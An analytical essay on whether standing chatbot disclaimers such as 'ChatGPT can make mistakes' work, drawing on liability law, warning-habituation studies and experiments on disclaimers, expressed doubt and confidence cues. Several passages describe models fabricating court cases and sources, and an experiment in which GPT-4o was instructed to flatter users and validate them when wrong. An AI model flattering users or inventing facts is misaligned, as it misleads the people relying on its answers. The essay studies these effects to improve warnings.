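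The case was about unsupported claims, and the FTC did not need to decide whether a disclaimer would have excused them. Under its general advertising guidance, a disclosure may qualify a claim, but one that contradicts the claim will not stop the advertisement from being deceptive. Putting "may be inaccurate" under "robot lawyer" would therefore be risky. The rule applies less clearly to the large chatbots, whose makers tend to advertise general usefulness and seldom promise that a particular answer will be right.

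Advertising also affects the argument about expected faults. If buyers' expectations decide whether a product is defective, a company can't reasonably ask a court to consider only its warnings. Everything it has told buyers is relevant, including a launch event where the model diagnoses an illness or drafts a contract.

### Who can prevent the error

The case for the warnings is that companies are being honest about a limit nobody knows how to remove. Users get something useful, often for free, and are told plainly about the risk. They also know, as the company doesn't, whether a date is for a pub quiz or an affidavit, so they can better decide how much to check it. If companies had to pay for every false sentence, they might withdraw the product or make it refuse most questions about medicine and law, where some people have nobody else to ask.

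The opposing case is that users bear the consequences of a fault that only the maker can reduce. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that companies use contract terms to make consumers supervise AI they "do not and cannot understand". On this view, calling the user a supervisor does little for safety and mainly gives the company someone to blame, which Tschider calls a "liability shield".

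The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described the same pattern outside contract law. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human in a complicated automated system can protect the technology in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they seldom did, with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error, but Elish argues that automation had contributed to the error by leaving pilots with too little practice at flying by hand.

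Like the pilots, chatbot users receive control at the moment when the system fails, but they get no alarm, since a false answer looks like a true one. Most of them are also under no time pressure and can open another source. The comparison fits lawyers least well, because their profession already obliged them to check what they file, and courts have sanctioned them on that basis. It fits much better when the user is a patient reading an explanation of laboratory results, who could not judge the answer even with an hour to try.

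A principle from the economics of law, associated with Guido Calabresi, places the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For AI errors, that is sometimes the user and sometimes the developer. A lawyer can look up whether a court case exists in a minute or two, and no developer can guarantee that a model will never invent one. But if a developer left out a self-check that could have caught an error, in order to protect an accuracy score, then millions of users are each doing a check that the company could have done once. The standing disclaimer gives users the same instruction whether or not the company could have prevented the error.

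Courts can in principle draw this distinction under negligence law, because the test is whether the company took reasonable care. To prove that it didn't, a plaintiff needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and AI companies hold much of that evidence. Walters offered no such evidence, and the only expert the court heard on the subject was OpenAI's.

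## How a repeated warning loses attention

A notice can prevent an error only if somebody reads it and acts on it. In the psychologist Michael Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model, a warning must pass through a series of stages, any of which can stop it. In a simplified version, the user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe that it applies to the case at hand, and act on it. If half the people who reach each of these four stages get past it, only one in sixteen acts on the warning.

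### Where a line under the text box fails

A standing disclaimer is easy to miss from the start because the user is reading the answer above it and the disclaimer never changes. Web browsers once used similar signals to show whether a site was secure. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) describe an eye-tracking study in which none of the 16 participants looked at the lock icon while browsing normally.

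It is hard to find out whether people notice a chatbot's disclaimer by asking them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who were shown an AI label before a chat remembered it afterwards, but 29.5% of a control group who saw no label also reported seeing one. Todkar's small survey in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) had a similar problem. Its 52 participants read short passages of advice and rated, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Passages with a disclaimer averaged between 3.23 and 3.40, depending on where it appeared, and passages without one averaged 3.12. Todkar takes a low score for banners above passages about AI as a sign of "banner blindness", the habit of skipping parts of a page that usually hold nothing useful. The habit may be real, but these ratings are weak evidence of it, because participants also reported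 being influenced when there was no disclaimer.

Suppose the user does read the line. The words "AI can make mistakes" are easy enough to understand, and most regular users know it already. Respondents to a survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave low marks to general statements of this kind and preferred a direct instruction such as "double-check for accuracy". By that standard, ChatGPT's current line, with its "Check important info", is better than the one it replaced. (A preference for one wording doesn't show that it leads to more checking.)

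The user must then believe that the warning applies to the answer on the screen, and most attentive users probably don't. The same warning appears under a correct answer about the capital of France and under an invented court case, so users have to decide for themselves which answers to doubt.

The warning is also harder to act on than a browser warning, which usually has a button that takes the user back to safety. To follow "Check important info", the user has to decide what is important, find another source and compare the two, which for some questions means doing the research again. Larger type under the text box would help people notice the line but would not resolve the other difficulties.

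### Habituation in the scanner

A new user may well read the disclaimer on the first day. Evidence about what happens over the following weeks has to come from research on habituation, and nearly all the relevant experiments concern computer security warnings, not chatbots.

The usual explanation is that the brain forms a mental model of a stimulus at the first encounter and responds less to later stimuli that match it. The response returns when the stimulus changes, and partly returns after time away, because the mental model fades. A footer that is identical under every answer always matches the mental model, which has little time to fade if the user sees the footer every day.

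Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to observe habituation in 25 people. They compared ordinary warnings with "polymorphic" ones, which change appearance each time they are shown. Of the twelve kinds of change they tried, four held attention best: adding a symbol, turning the background red, and making the warning jiggle or zoom as it appeared. Brain regions related to attention habituated less to the changing warnings. The researchers then tested these four changes with 80 people on their own computers, using mouse movements as a proxy for attention, and again found less habituation than with conventional warnings.

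The abstract of another fMRI study reports a "dramatic drop" in the brain's visual processing centers after only the second exposure to a warning, with further decreases after that (quoted in Schneier on Security, *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, 2015).

None of this work showed whether attention returns after a rest. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eye movements in one session a day, held at the same hour, for five days. In each session, participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Twenty security warnings appeared four times without changing, and another twenty appeared in four different forms. The rest were pictures of ordinary software, including twenty new ones each day so that the researchers could tell habituation from tiredness.

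Participants' gaze paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a fall of about 19%. Within a day, the number of these pauses, called fixations, fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repeat, or roughly three quarters over a warning's four showings. It rose by 0.37 overnight, recovering about half of the day's loss. By the last day, the scans showed no significant recovery. Changing warnings lost attention more slowly than fixed ones, but their overnight recovery was no greater.

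A 19% fall in fixations isn't alarming in itself. The participants were lying in a scanner with nothing else to look at, and someone who recognizes a warning may need fewer glances to respond to it correctly. Vance and colleagues accept that people can pay less attention to a warning and still obey it, so they also ran an experiment on behavior.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

The researchers built an app store for Android phones and had students use it on their own devices every weekday for three weeks. Each day, the students had to install and rank three apps from a list of ten. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students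 had to pass a quiz on these rules and were warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The analysis covers 102 students, who saw about five warnings a day. Just over a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. Among the 55 students whose warning always looked the same, the rate of refusing forbidden apps fell from 87% at the start to 55% at the end. Among the 47 whose warning kept changing in appearance, it fell from 87% to 76%. In the statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% when the warning was fixed and by about 1.2% when it varied. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, though that estimate is imprecise.

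In a survey at the end, the students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, against 2.0 for harmless ones such as setting an alarm. So they had habituated to the warning, responding to it less, apparently without becoming acclimatized to the danger. If chatbot users are similar, their indifference to the footer is poor evidence that they have come to accept fabrication.

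The decline may have another cause. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that they could safely ignore the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that ignoring the changing warnings was just as harmless, yet students kept heeding most of them. This explains the 21-point gap between the groups at the end well, but not the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings, which could have either cause. Both causes probably affect chatbot users. Most answers are right, so users learn, correctly, that ignoring the notice usually does them no harm. A company could slow the loss of attention by changing the notice's color every week, but users would still learn that they can usually ignore it safely.

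Chatbot users also see their notice far more often than the students in the app experiment saw warnings. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) recorded the chats of 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude, who received 3,503 answers in one week, or about 78 each. The students saw about 71 warnings each in three weeks. They had to respond to every one, whereas a chatbot user can ignore the footer from the first day. The fall from 87% to 55% therefore can't be used to estimate the figures for a footer, where the starting level is probably much lower.

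Some users may already be habituated to warnings before they see a chatbot's disclaimer. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that people who tune out ordinary notifications may tune out security warnings too. People are also slow to notice changes to a familiar notice. In an earlier online experiment that *Tuning Out Security Warnings* summarizes, only 14% of participants recognized immediately that the text had changed in a dialog box they had been dismissing. If the same holds for footers, few people will have noticed when ChatGPT's footer gained its instruction to check.

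### Browser warnings that people heeded

Before 2013, laboratory studies had given security experts the impression that users would click through nearly any warning. Akhawe, then at Berkeley, and Felt, at Google, checked this against what people did at home and at work, using anonymized reports that Chrome and Firefox collect from consenting users. The reports covered 25,405,944 warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. Each warning filled the page and let the user leave or continue to the site.

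| Warning | Browser | Times shown | Users who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (site may infect the computer) | Firefox | 2,163,866 | 7.2% |
| Malware | Chrome | 6,040,082 | 23.2% |
| Phishing (site may steal passwords) | Firefox | 100,004 | 9.1% |
| Phishing | Chrome | 386,350 | 18.0% |
| SSL (browser can't verify the site's identity) | Firefox | 10,976 | 33.0% |
| SSL | Chrome | 16,704,666 | 70.2% |

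People heeded five of the six types of warning most of the time. But two thirds of the 25 million warnings were of the sixth type, Chrome's SSL warnings, which people mostly clicked through. If each type's click-through rate held for all its warnings, people continued past roughly half of the total.

Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, but SSL warnings often came from harmless sites with a badly configured server, so ignoring them was often reasonable. Chrome also repeated its SSL warning at every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a site that the user had approved. Someone who leaves one suspect site and visits another nine times therefore has a click-through rate of 90% in Chrome and 50% in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the repetition also made Chrome's users pay less attention to the warnings. The most common SSL error in Chrome made up 56% of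 cases, and users continued past it 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of cases, and users continued past those warnings 57.4% of the time, about half of them within 2.7 seconds.

The study fits the research on habituation better than it first appears to. Chrome installations that showed any malware warning during the month or so of measurement showed fewer than three on average. People heeded these warnings, which, unlike a chatbot's footer, were rare and nearly always right.

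Whether a warning interrupts the user also matters. A browser warning replaces the page the user asked for, so the user has to choose before going on, and the safe choice takes one click. In a laboratory study of 60 people that Akhawe and Felt review, nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning fell for simulated phishing, compared with 45% of those who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning and 90% of those who saw its passive one. The gap between the two interrupting warnings is as large as the gap between Internet Explorer's interrupting and passive warnings, so the design of the interruption must matter a lot too.

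Turning a chatbot's footer into a pop-up may not be enough. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which writers had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before they edited an AI-written paragraph. The disclaimer had no reliable effect on how often they edited. Extra clicks did not seem to deter browser users much either. The pop-up had no connection to the particular paragraph the writer was editing, whereas a browser's warning appears because the browser has found something wrong with a particular site, and most pages don't trigger one.

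### What a notice on every answer tells the user

Even a user who read the footer with full attention every time would learn little from it about which answers are false. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 5 of them are false. The footer appears with all 100, so an answer with the footer has a 5 in 100 chance of being false, the same as before the user looked at the footer.

Now suppose the company replaces the notice with a cue that appears only beside answers an automatic check flags as doubtful. The check flags 4 of the 5 false answers and wrongly flags 10 of the 95 true ones.

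| What the user sees | False answers | True answers | Chance that the answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on every answer | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Cue present | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Cue absent | 1 | 85 | 1.2% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a marked answer is false are the odds before seeing the mark, multiplied by the share of false answers that carry the mark and divided by the share of true answers that carry it. For the cue, the ratio of these shares is 80% to 10.5%, or 7.6, which turns odds of 5 to 95 into odds of 4 to 10. For the permanent notice, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, whatever the notice's wording, color or size.

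The cue also makes checking manageable. A user who checks the 14 marked answers can catch up to 4 of the 5 errors. Fourteen answers chosen at random would include only 0.7 errors on average, and a user who strictly followed the permanent notice would have to check all 100. However, the cue misses one false answer, and users may trust that answer more than they otherwise would because it is unmarked.

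A permanent notice probably helps new users most. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) suggests that disclaimers may work best on new users or in short interactions, before people have learned to ignore them, but its experiment did not test this.

Existing cues are much worse than the invented one in the example above. Elangovan and colleagues' tool is a browser extension that sends each answer to a second AI model, from a different company, which checks for fourteen kinds of problem. In the week when users could see the results, it flagged 43.9% of answers. Many flags repeated a concern from a moment earlier, and counting each run of repeats as one episode lowers the figure to 31.2%. The most common flag, for a potential hallucination, appeared on about one in eight answers. If a cue in the example above marked 44 answers out of 100 and caught all five false ones, a marked answer would have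 an 11% chance of being false. That is about twice the starting figure, but users could soon stop noticing a warning beside nearly every second answer too.

The tool flagged flattery and privacy problems as well as invented facts, so its overall rate overstates how often a cue for hallucination alone would appear. It is also hard to tell how many flags were wrong. The researchers labelled a test set of 100 conversations. The AI auditor agreed with them on whether a conversation had any problem 75% of the time, and an independent human annotator agreed 71% of the time.

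People seem more willing to look at a mark attached to a particular message. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype of a tool that exposes manipulation by chatbots. The participants engaged most with tags beneath individual messages and rarely used a panel that stayed open beside the conversation. But the panel held far more text than a footer does, and several participants found it overwhelming, so its permanence may not be why they rarely used it.

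### The missing study of chatbot footers

No published study appears to have tracked how much attention people pay to a chatbot's standing disclaimer over weeks of use. Writers on the subject tend to rely on assumptions instead. *Caveat Lector* (2024), which discusses AI in legal practice, quotes ChatGPT's footer and says "it can be assumed" that most users will ignore it. That assumption is sensible, and the security research supports it.

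The closest studies each leave out something essential. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked readers' eyes in a laboratory, but the texts were news articles with notices about the use of AI. Todkar's survey covered accuracy disclaimers, but it took less than ten minutes and relied on self-reports. Elangovan and colleagues followed real chatbot use for two weeks, but the flags were visible only in the second week. They also paid participants a bonus of up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to keep looking that ordinary users don't have.

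A chatbot company could collect much better evidence, just as Google and Mozilla could supply data that no laboratory had. It could hide the disclaimer from a random tenth of new users and compare the two groups month by month, counting how often people open the sources linked in an answer or ask the chatbot to confirm a claim. The comparison would show whether the disclaimer leads people to check and whether any effect lasts beyond the first few weeks, though not where people were looking.

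## Whether warnings change what people do

No such comparison seems to be public, but several research teams have run shorter ones. They randomly assign some people to see a warning and others to see none, then compare what the two groups think or do, usually within a single session. These studies measure the warning's effect before people have had time to tune it out. A warning that makes no difference when people first see it is unlikely to make one in their hundredth conversation.

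### ChatGPT's own warning

The most direct test used the wording of ChatGPT's own warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three deliberately ambiguous written cases, in which the patient had signs of two possible diagnoses. After picking one diagnosis, each student read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, explaining why the other was correct, and could then switch or stay. One group saw "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other did not.

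Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 means no difference), with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the unwarned group's rate of 15.3%, that range corresponds to switching rates of about 8% to 32% with the warning. The data are therefore consistent with a warning that has no effect, one that halves how often students defer to ChatGPT, or one that doubles it, so the experiment doesn't establish that warnings fail.

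Kıyak and colleagues think the warning had little to work on, because the students paid so little attention to ChatGPT in the first place. They measured this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice as a share of the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose you guess that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, a chatbot says 500, and you settle on 350. You moved 50 of the possible 200 toward the chatbot's answer, so you gave its advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if you ignore the advice and 1 if you adopt it. The students' average weight was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of experiments on advice. On this account, their trust in ChatGPT was already so low that a warning could not reduce it much.

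That may be right, but the comparison is imprecise. A person either changes a diagnosis or keeps it, so each decision scores 0 or 1 and the average is roughly the share of decisions that changed. Someone who would shift a numerical estimate 30% of the way toward an adviser's might never change a diagnosis.

The experiment also included no wrong advice. Each case fitted both diagnoses, so neither switching nor staying showed whether a student could catch an error. The results therefore concern reliance in general, and we can learn little from them about overreliance. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of the warned group tended to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059). The warning may have led a few of them to argue back without changing what they decided.

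### Doubting, checking and relying

The review by Blanchard and colleagues separates skepticism, verification and reliance, any of which can happen without the others. A patient may doubt what a chatbot says about a drug but follow it anyway because the doctor's office is closed. A lawyer who has looked up every case in a chatbot's draft relies on it heavily, with good reason.

People who argue about whether disclaimers "work" often have different reactions in mind. A warning that lowers people's trust score for a chatbot has made them more skeptical, but they may still follow its advice. If they follow less of the advice, they may be rejecting good answers along with bad ones. Most studies in the review neglected doubt, but some disclaimer experiments asked people for their opinion of the AI without giving them any decisions to make.

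### Slightly lower opinions of the AI

The largest experiment concerns flattery, not fabrication. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the eight-turn conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. Another added that the chatbot may "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the most severe also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

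The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measure. Both banners about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither reliably changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or whether they intended to apologize or make amends.

The study's title draws a sharp line between perception and influence, but the results are less clear-cut. The two banners about flattery lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 by which they lowered rated objectivity. One result was statistically significant and the other wasn't, but that doesn't make them very different. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the intervals for belief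 in being right extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so a modest benefit is still possible. The evidence against a benefit is firmer for making amends, where the estimates were 0.06 in the helpful direction for one banner and practically zero for the other.

Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether labels about hallucination have the same limits. The question is fair, but hallucinations differ from flattery in that users can check them against outside sources. A reader who suspects that a court case is invented can look it up, whereas no source can settle whether someone was right to leave a friend out of a party. Flattery may also work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling.

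*AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested a disclaimer on factual material. In October 2023, 508 adults in Germany imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot. Half of them also saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no statistically significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their rating of its objectivity fell significantly, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set beforehand to count as an effect.

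This result probably doesn't contradict the flattery experiment, where warnings did lower trust. On a common scale, the disclaimer lowered rated trustworthiness by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is within the range that Ibrahim and colleagues detected with five times as many people. The most likely reading of both studies is that a general warning makes people think slightly worse of a chatbot.

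Other things mattered far more in the sunscreen study, above all what people already thought of chatbots. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues attributed the same information to either a scientist or the chatbot. The scientist scored 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. So people do respond to information about a source, but a generic disclaimer is a weak form of it. In the disclaimer study, 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the chatbot's data. Excluding them did not change the result, but it left only about 230 people, too few to detect a small effect.

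The information about sunscreen was correct. If the disclaimer had sharply reduced belief in it, the result would have counted as a success for disclaimers, even though the participants would have been worse informed.

Todkar claims instead that a disclaimer can backfire by making the AI seem honest. The idea is reasonable, since people often like an adviser who admits to limits, but the only support for it is written comments from a survey of 52 people, one of whom said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Todkar does not report whether people trusted passages more with a disclaimer than without one, and the claim depends on that comparison. In the larger experiments, every significant change in trust was a decrease. A few users may well take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but there is no good evidence that the average user does.

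A German university unintentionally set up something close to a test of ChatGPT's standing disclaimer. It gave students and staff its own chatbot, which ran by default on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The university's chatbot warned about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT had its usual warning under the text box. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 116 people who regularly used both. On five-point scales, respondents trusted the university's chatbot more (3.60 against 3.08) and reported noticing fewer hallucinations in it (3.23 against 3.85).

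The university's chatbot does not seem to have been more accurate than ChatGPT. When Hannig and colleagues asked both 50 questions about common misconceptions, the university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the lack of a warning in the chat may have made users less alert. The university's logo might have had the same effect. People also used ChatGPT more often, and for private matters as well as work, so they had more opportunities to see it make mistakes.

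People said they were about equally careful with both chatbots, for instance in checking important information elsewhere (4.18 and 4.13 out of 5). If ChatGPT's footer had been prompting them to check, they should have reported more caution with ChatGPT. However, the three questions about caution did not form a very reliable scale, and the answers were self-reported. Hannig and colleagues recommend adding a warning to the university's chat window, which would be easy to do, but their survey doesn't show that it would help.

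### Less use of bad advice, and sometimes of good

To test whether a warning improves decisions, researchers need a mix of right and wrong advice, and must know which is which. The experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had 400 participants and two kinds of problem. One was a pair of difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The other was guessing how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

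A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the chatbot might not know their full situation. A third group saw advice with some words highlighted in red or pink to show the model's uncertainty about which word to write. The fourth group saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so they had to finish the reasoning themselves.

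These LSAT results cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Bad advice here means advice that would not have improved that answer.

| Shown with the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |

People were nearly as likely to follow plain advice when it was bad as when it was good. All three additions reduced the use of bad advice. Highlighting and the unstated answer seem to have reduced the use of good advice too, although neither drop was statistically significant. The disclaimer did not reduce the use of good advice, so the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62. This is the best result any experiment has produced for a fixed disclaimer.

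This didn't carry over to the jars, where people could move part of the way toward the advice. The researchers counted reliance at several cutoffs for how far people moved (the "weight of advice"). If only near-complete adoption counts, the disclaimer reduced the use of bad advice from 32% to 21%, but the use of good advice also fell from 47% to 39%, though the second drop was not significant. People relied on the advice a little less but didn't get clearly better at telling good advice from bad.

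The LSAT result is fragile for other reasons. The improvement in the ratio has a p-value of 0.04, and the paper makes three dozen such comparisons at the usual 5% threshold. One or two would pass by chance even if nothing worked. The accuracy of the final answers also didn't differ significantly between the groups. Across all groups, accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. Someone who always chose correctly between the advice and their own answer would have reached 62.1%.

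The disclaimer was also more likely to work in this setting than in a chatbot. It came at the end of the advice, where people were already reading, and they saw it at most four times. They had also committed to an answer first, which gives people a position to defend. On the other hand, they could follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify the information only by thinking harder, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources.

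A classroom experiment by some of the same researchers removed that restriction. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*) gave students in a university databases course a tutor built on GPT-4, and 199 of them completed the assignment. For about half, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply with a caution about its limits and a reminder to check. The model wrote a new caution each time, so the wording varied, but one appeared whether the reply was right or wrong.

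Students answered the first question alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help, which was poor. On a question worth one mark, the average score fell by 0.10 after the revision, while students' confidence in their answer rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. The average score fell by 0.05 among students who saw the cautions and by 0.14 among those who did not. The p-value was 0.06, so the result is suggestive at best. Bo and colleagues state more firmly that the disclaimers improved performance.

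Warned students also wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average, compared with 22), and at least one asked it follow-up questions about its first answer. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, so the difference appeared in behavior rather than opinion. The flattery experiment found the reverse, with opinions changing more clearly than intentions. The difference in behavior is also weak evidence against the idea that warnings are useless to people who already distrust AI, because these students started out distrustful (3.15 out of 7 for trust in chatbots' answers).

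One student wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes it introduced into coursework, whereas a disclaimer says that the tutor is not responsible for them.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues (2025) tested general warnings against a misleading article in two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may mislead did not change how much the article influenced people's reasoning. A fuller explanation of why such information deserves less trust lowered trust in AI-generated information generally, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce that influence, which disappeared entirely only when people got both the explanation and the correction.

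People seem to find it hard to apply a general doubt to a specific text that reads well. Corrections require somebody to know what is wrong, and a chatbot company that could identify each false claim would remove it instead of correcting it afterward. A company can more easily mark the answers that are more likely to be false.

### Doubt expressed in the answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the simplest mark of this kind, an expression of doubt at the start of an answer. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone look things up freely. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links to sources, from what they took to be an AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot and were right for four questions and wrong for four. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as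 "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems", and a control group saw no expressions of doubt.

| Group | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
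| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt raised overall accuracy by about nine points, with no loss on questions the AI had answered correctly. Impersonal wording had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people who saw a wrong answer did much worse than people who had no AI. The separate results for right and wrong AI answers come from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

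The bottom row makes AI look worse than it is, because no chatbot company would sell a product that was wrong half the time, as this AI was. Based on the table, if people behaved the same way with a better system, plain answers would have to be right about 75% of the time for users to do as well as people without AI. With first-person doubt, 58% would be enough. These figures are rough, because real users would adapt to a better system and the questions the AI got wrong seem to have been harder, but they give an idea of how much it helps when an AI honestly says it isn't sure.

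Kim and colleagues decided at random which answers would express doubt, so the phrase appeared as often with right answers as with wrong ones. Like a permanent footer, it gave no information about which answers were false. It still helped, because the AI was so unreliable that almost any extra caution was useful. With a system that is right 95% of the time, doubts scattered at random would mostly lead people to check correct answers. The experiment shows that people react to doubt expressed inside an answer, but not that real expressions of doubt would lead them to the errors. That depends on whether the model is less sure of its answers when they are wrong.

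First-person doubt also seems to have made people more doubtful of answers that did not express it. When the AI was wrong and sounded certain, people who had seen first-person doubt elsewhere were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the control group. This result goes against the worry that users will trust unmarked answers too much. The impersonal wording had no such effect.

Participants in the experiment also said they had done their own internet search 34.1% of the time when an answer expressed first-person doubt, against 23.0% when it didn't. Such self-reports should be discounted somewhat, however. Participants reported that they had based between 64% and 72% of their answers partly on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. One person explained that if the title of a link agreed with the AI's answer, the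 answer must be right. An invented reference would pass that test, because a model that makes up a source gives it a suitable title. The gap between what participants reported and what they did is also a reason not to rely on the caution that users of the university chatbot reported.

People can interpret a system's expressed doubt in unintended ways. Most participants took it as a sign that the system could not find a good answer, but a few thought it was trying to seem human or thoughtful, and others thought it was protecting itself from blame, a suspicion people also have about the standing disclaimer.

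### Highlights, sources and matched confidence

A cue attached to a particular part of an answer does not always help. The highlighting in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* was more specific than any disclaimer because it marked individual words. Pink or red marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, and the stronger red marked those below about 37%. On the LSAT questions, the highlighting raised people's confidence more after they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they had made the right one.

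The likely reason is that the highlighting reflected the model's uncertainty about which word to use, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model may give "large" and "big" similar probabilities in a true sentence, yet assign a high probability to an invented name. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the highlighted words, so they could hardly allow for this.

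Sources and contradictions are more useful cues because readers can act on them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how features of an answer affected reliance among 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself, for example by calling one river longer but giving it the smaller length.

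A fluent explanation persuades people even when its conclusion is false, which is awkward for chatbot companies because their products explain nearly everything. The result for contradictions suggests that removing them from a model's prose could do harm if the facts remain wrong, because readers would lose one of the few signs of error they can see without checking another source.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem that random doubts do not solve. A language model assigns a probability to its answer, which gives some indication of whether the answer is right, but the model's usual prose does not convey this probability. People who read standard explanations overestimated how often the model was correct, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

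The researchers then changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using hesitant language when confidence was low and firm language when it was high. People's estimates of the model's accuracy became more realistic, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A standing disclaimer could at best have made their estimates more realistic. Steyvers and colleagues measured what people believed about the answers, not what they did with them, so it is still an inference that better judgment leads to better decisions, though a safer one than most in this field.

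Wording matched to a model's confidence is only as reliable as that confidence. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' expressions of doubt were a poor guide to their accuracy. Developers whose scoring rewards guessing have little reason to make those expressions more reliable.

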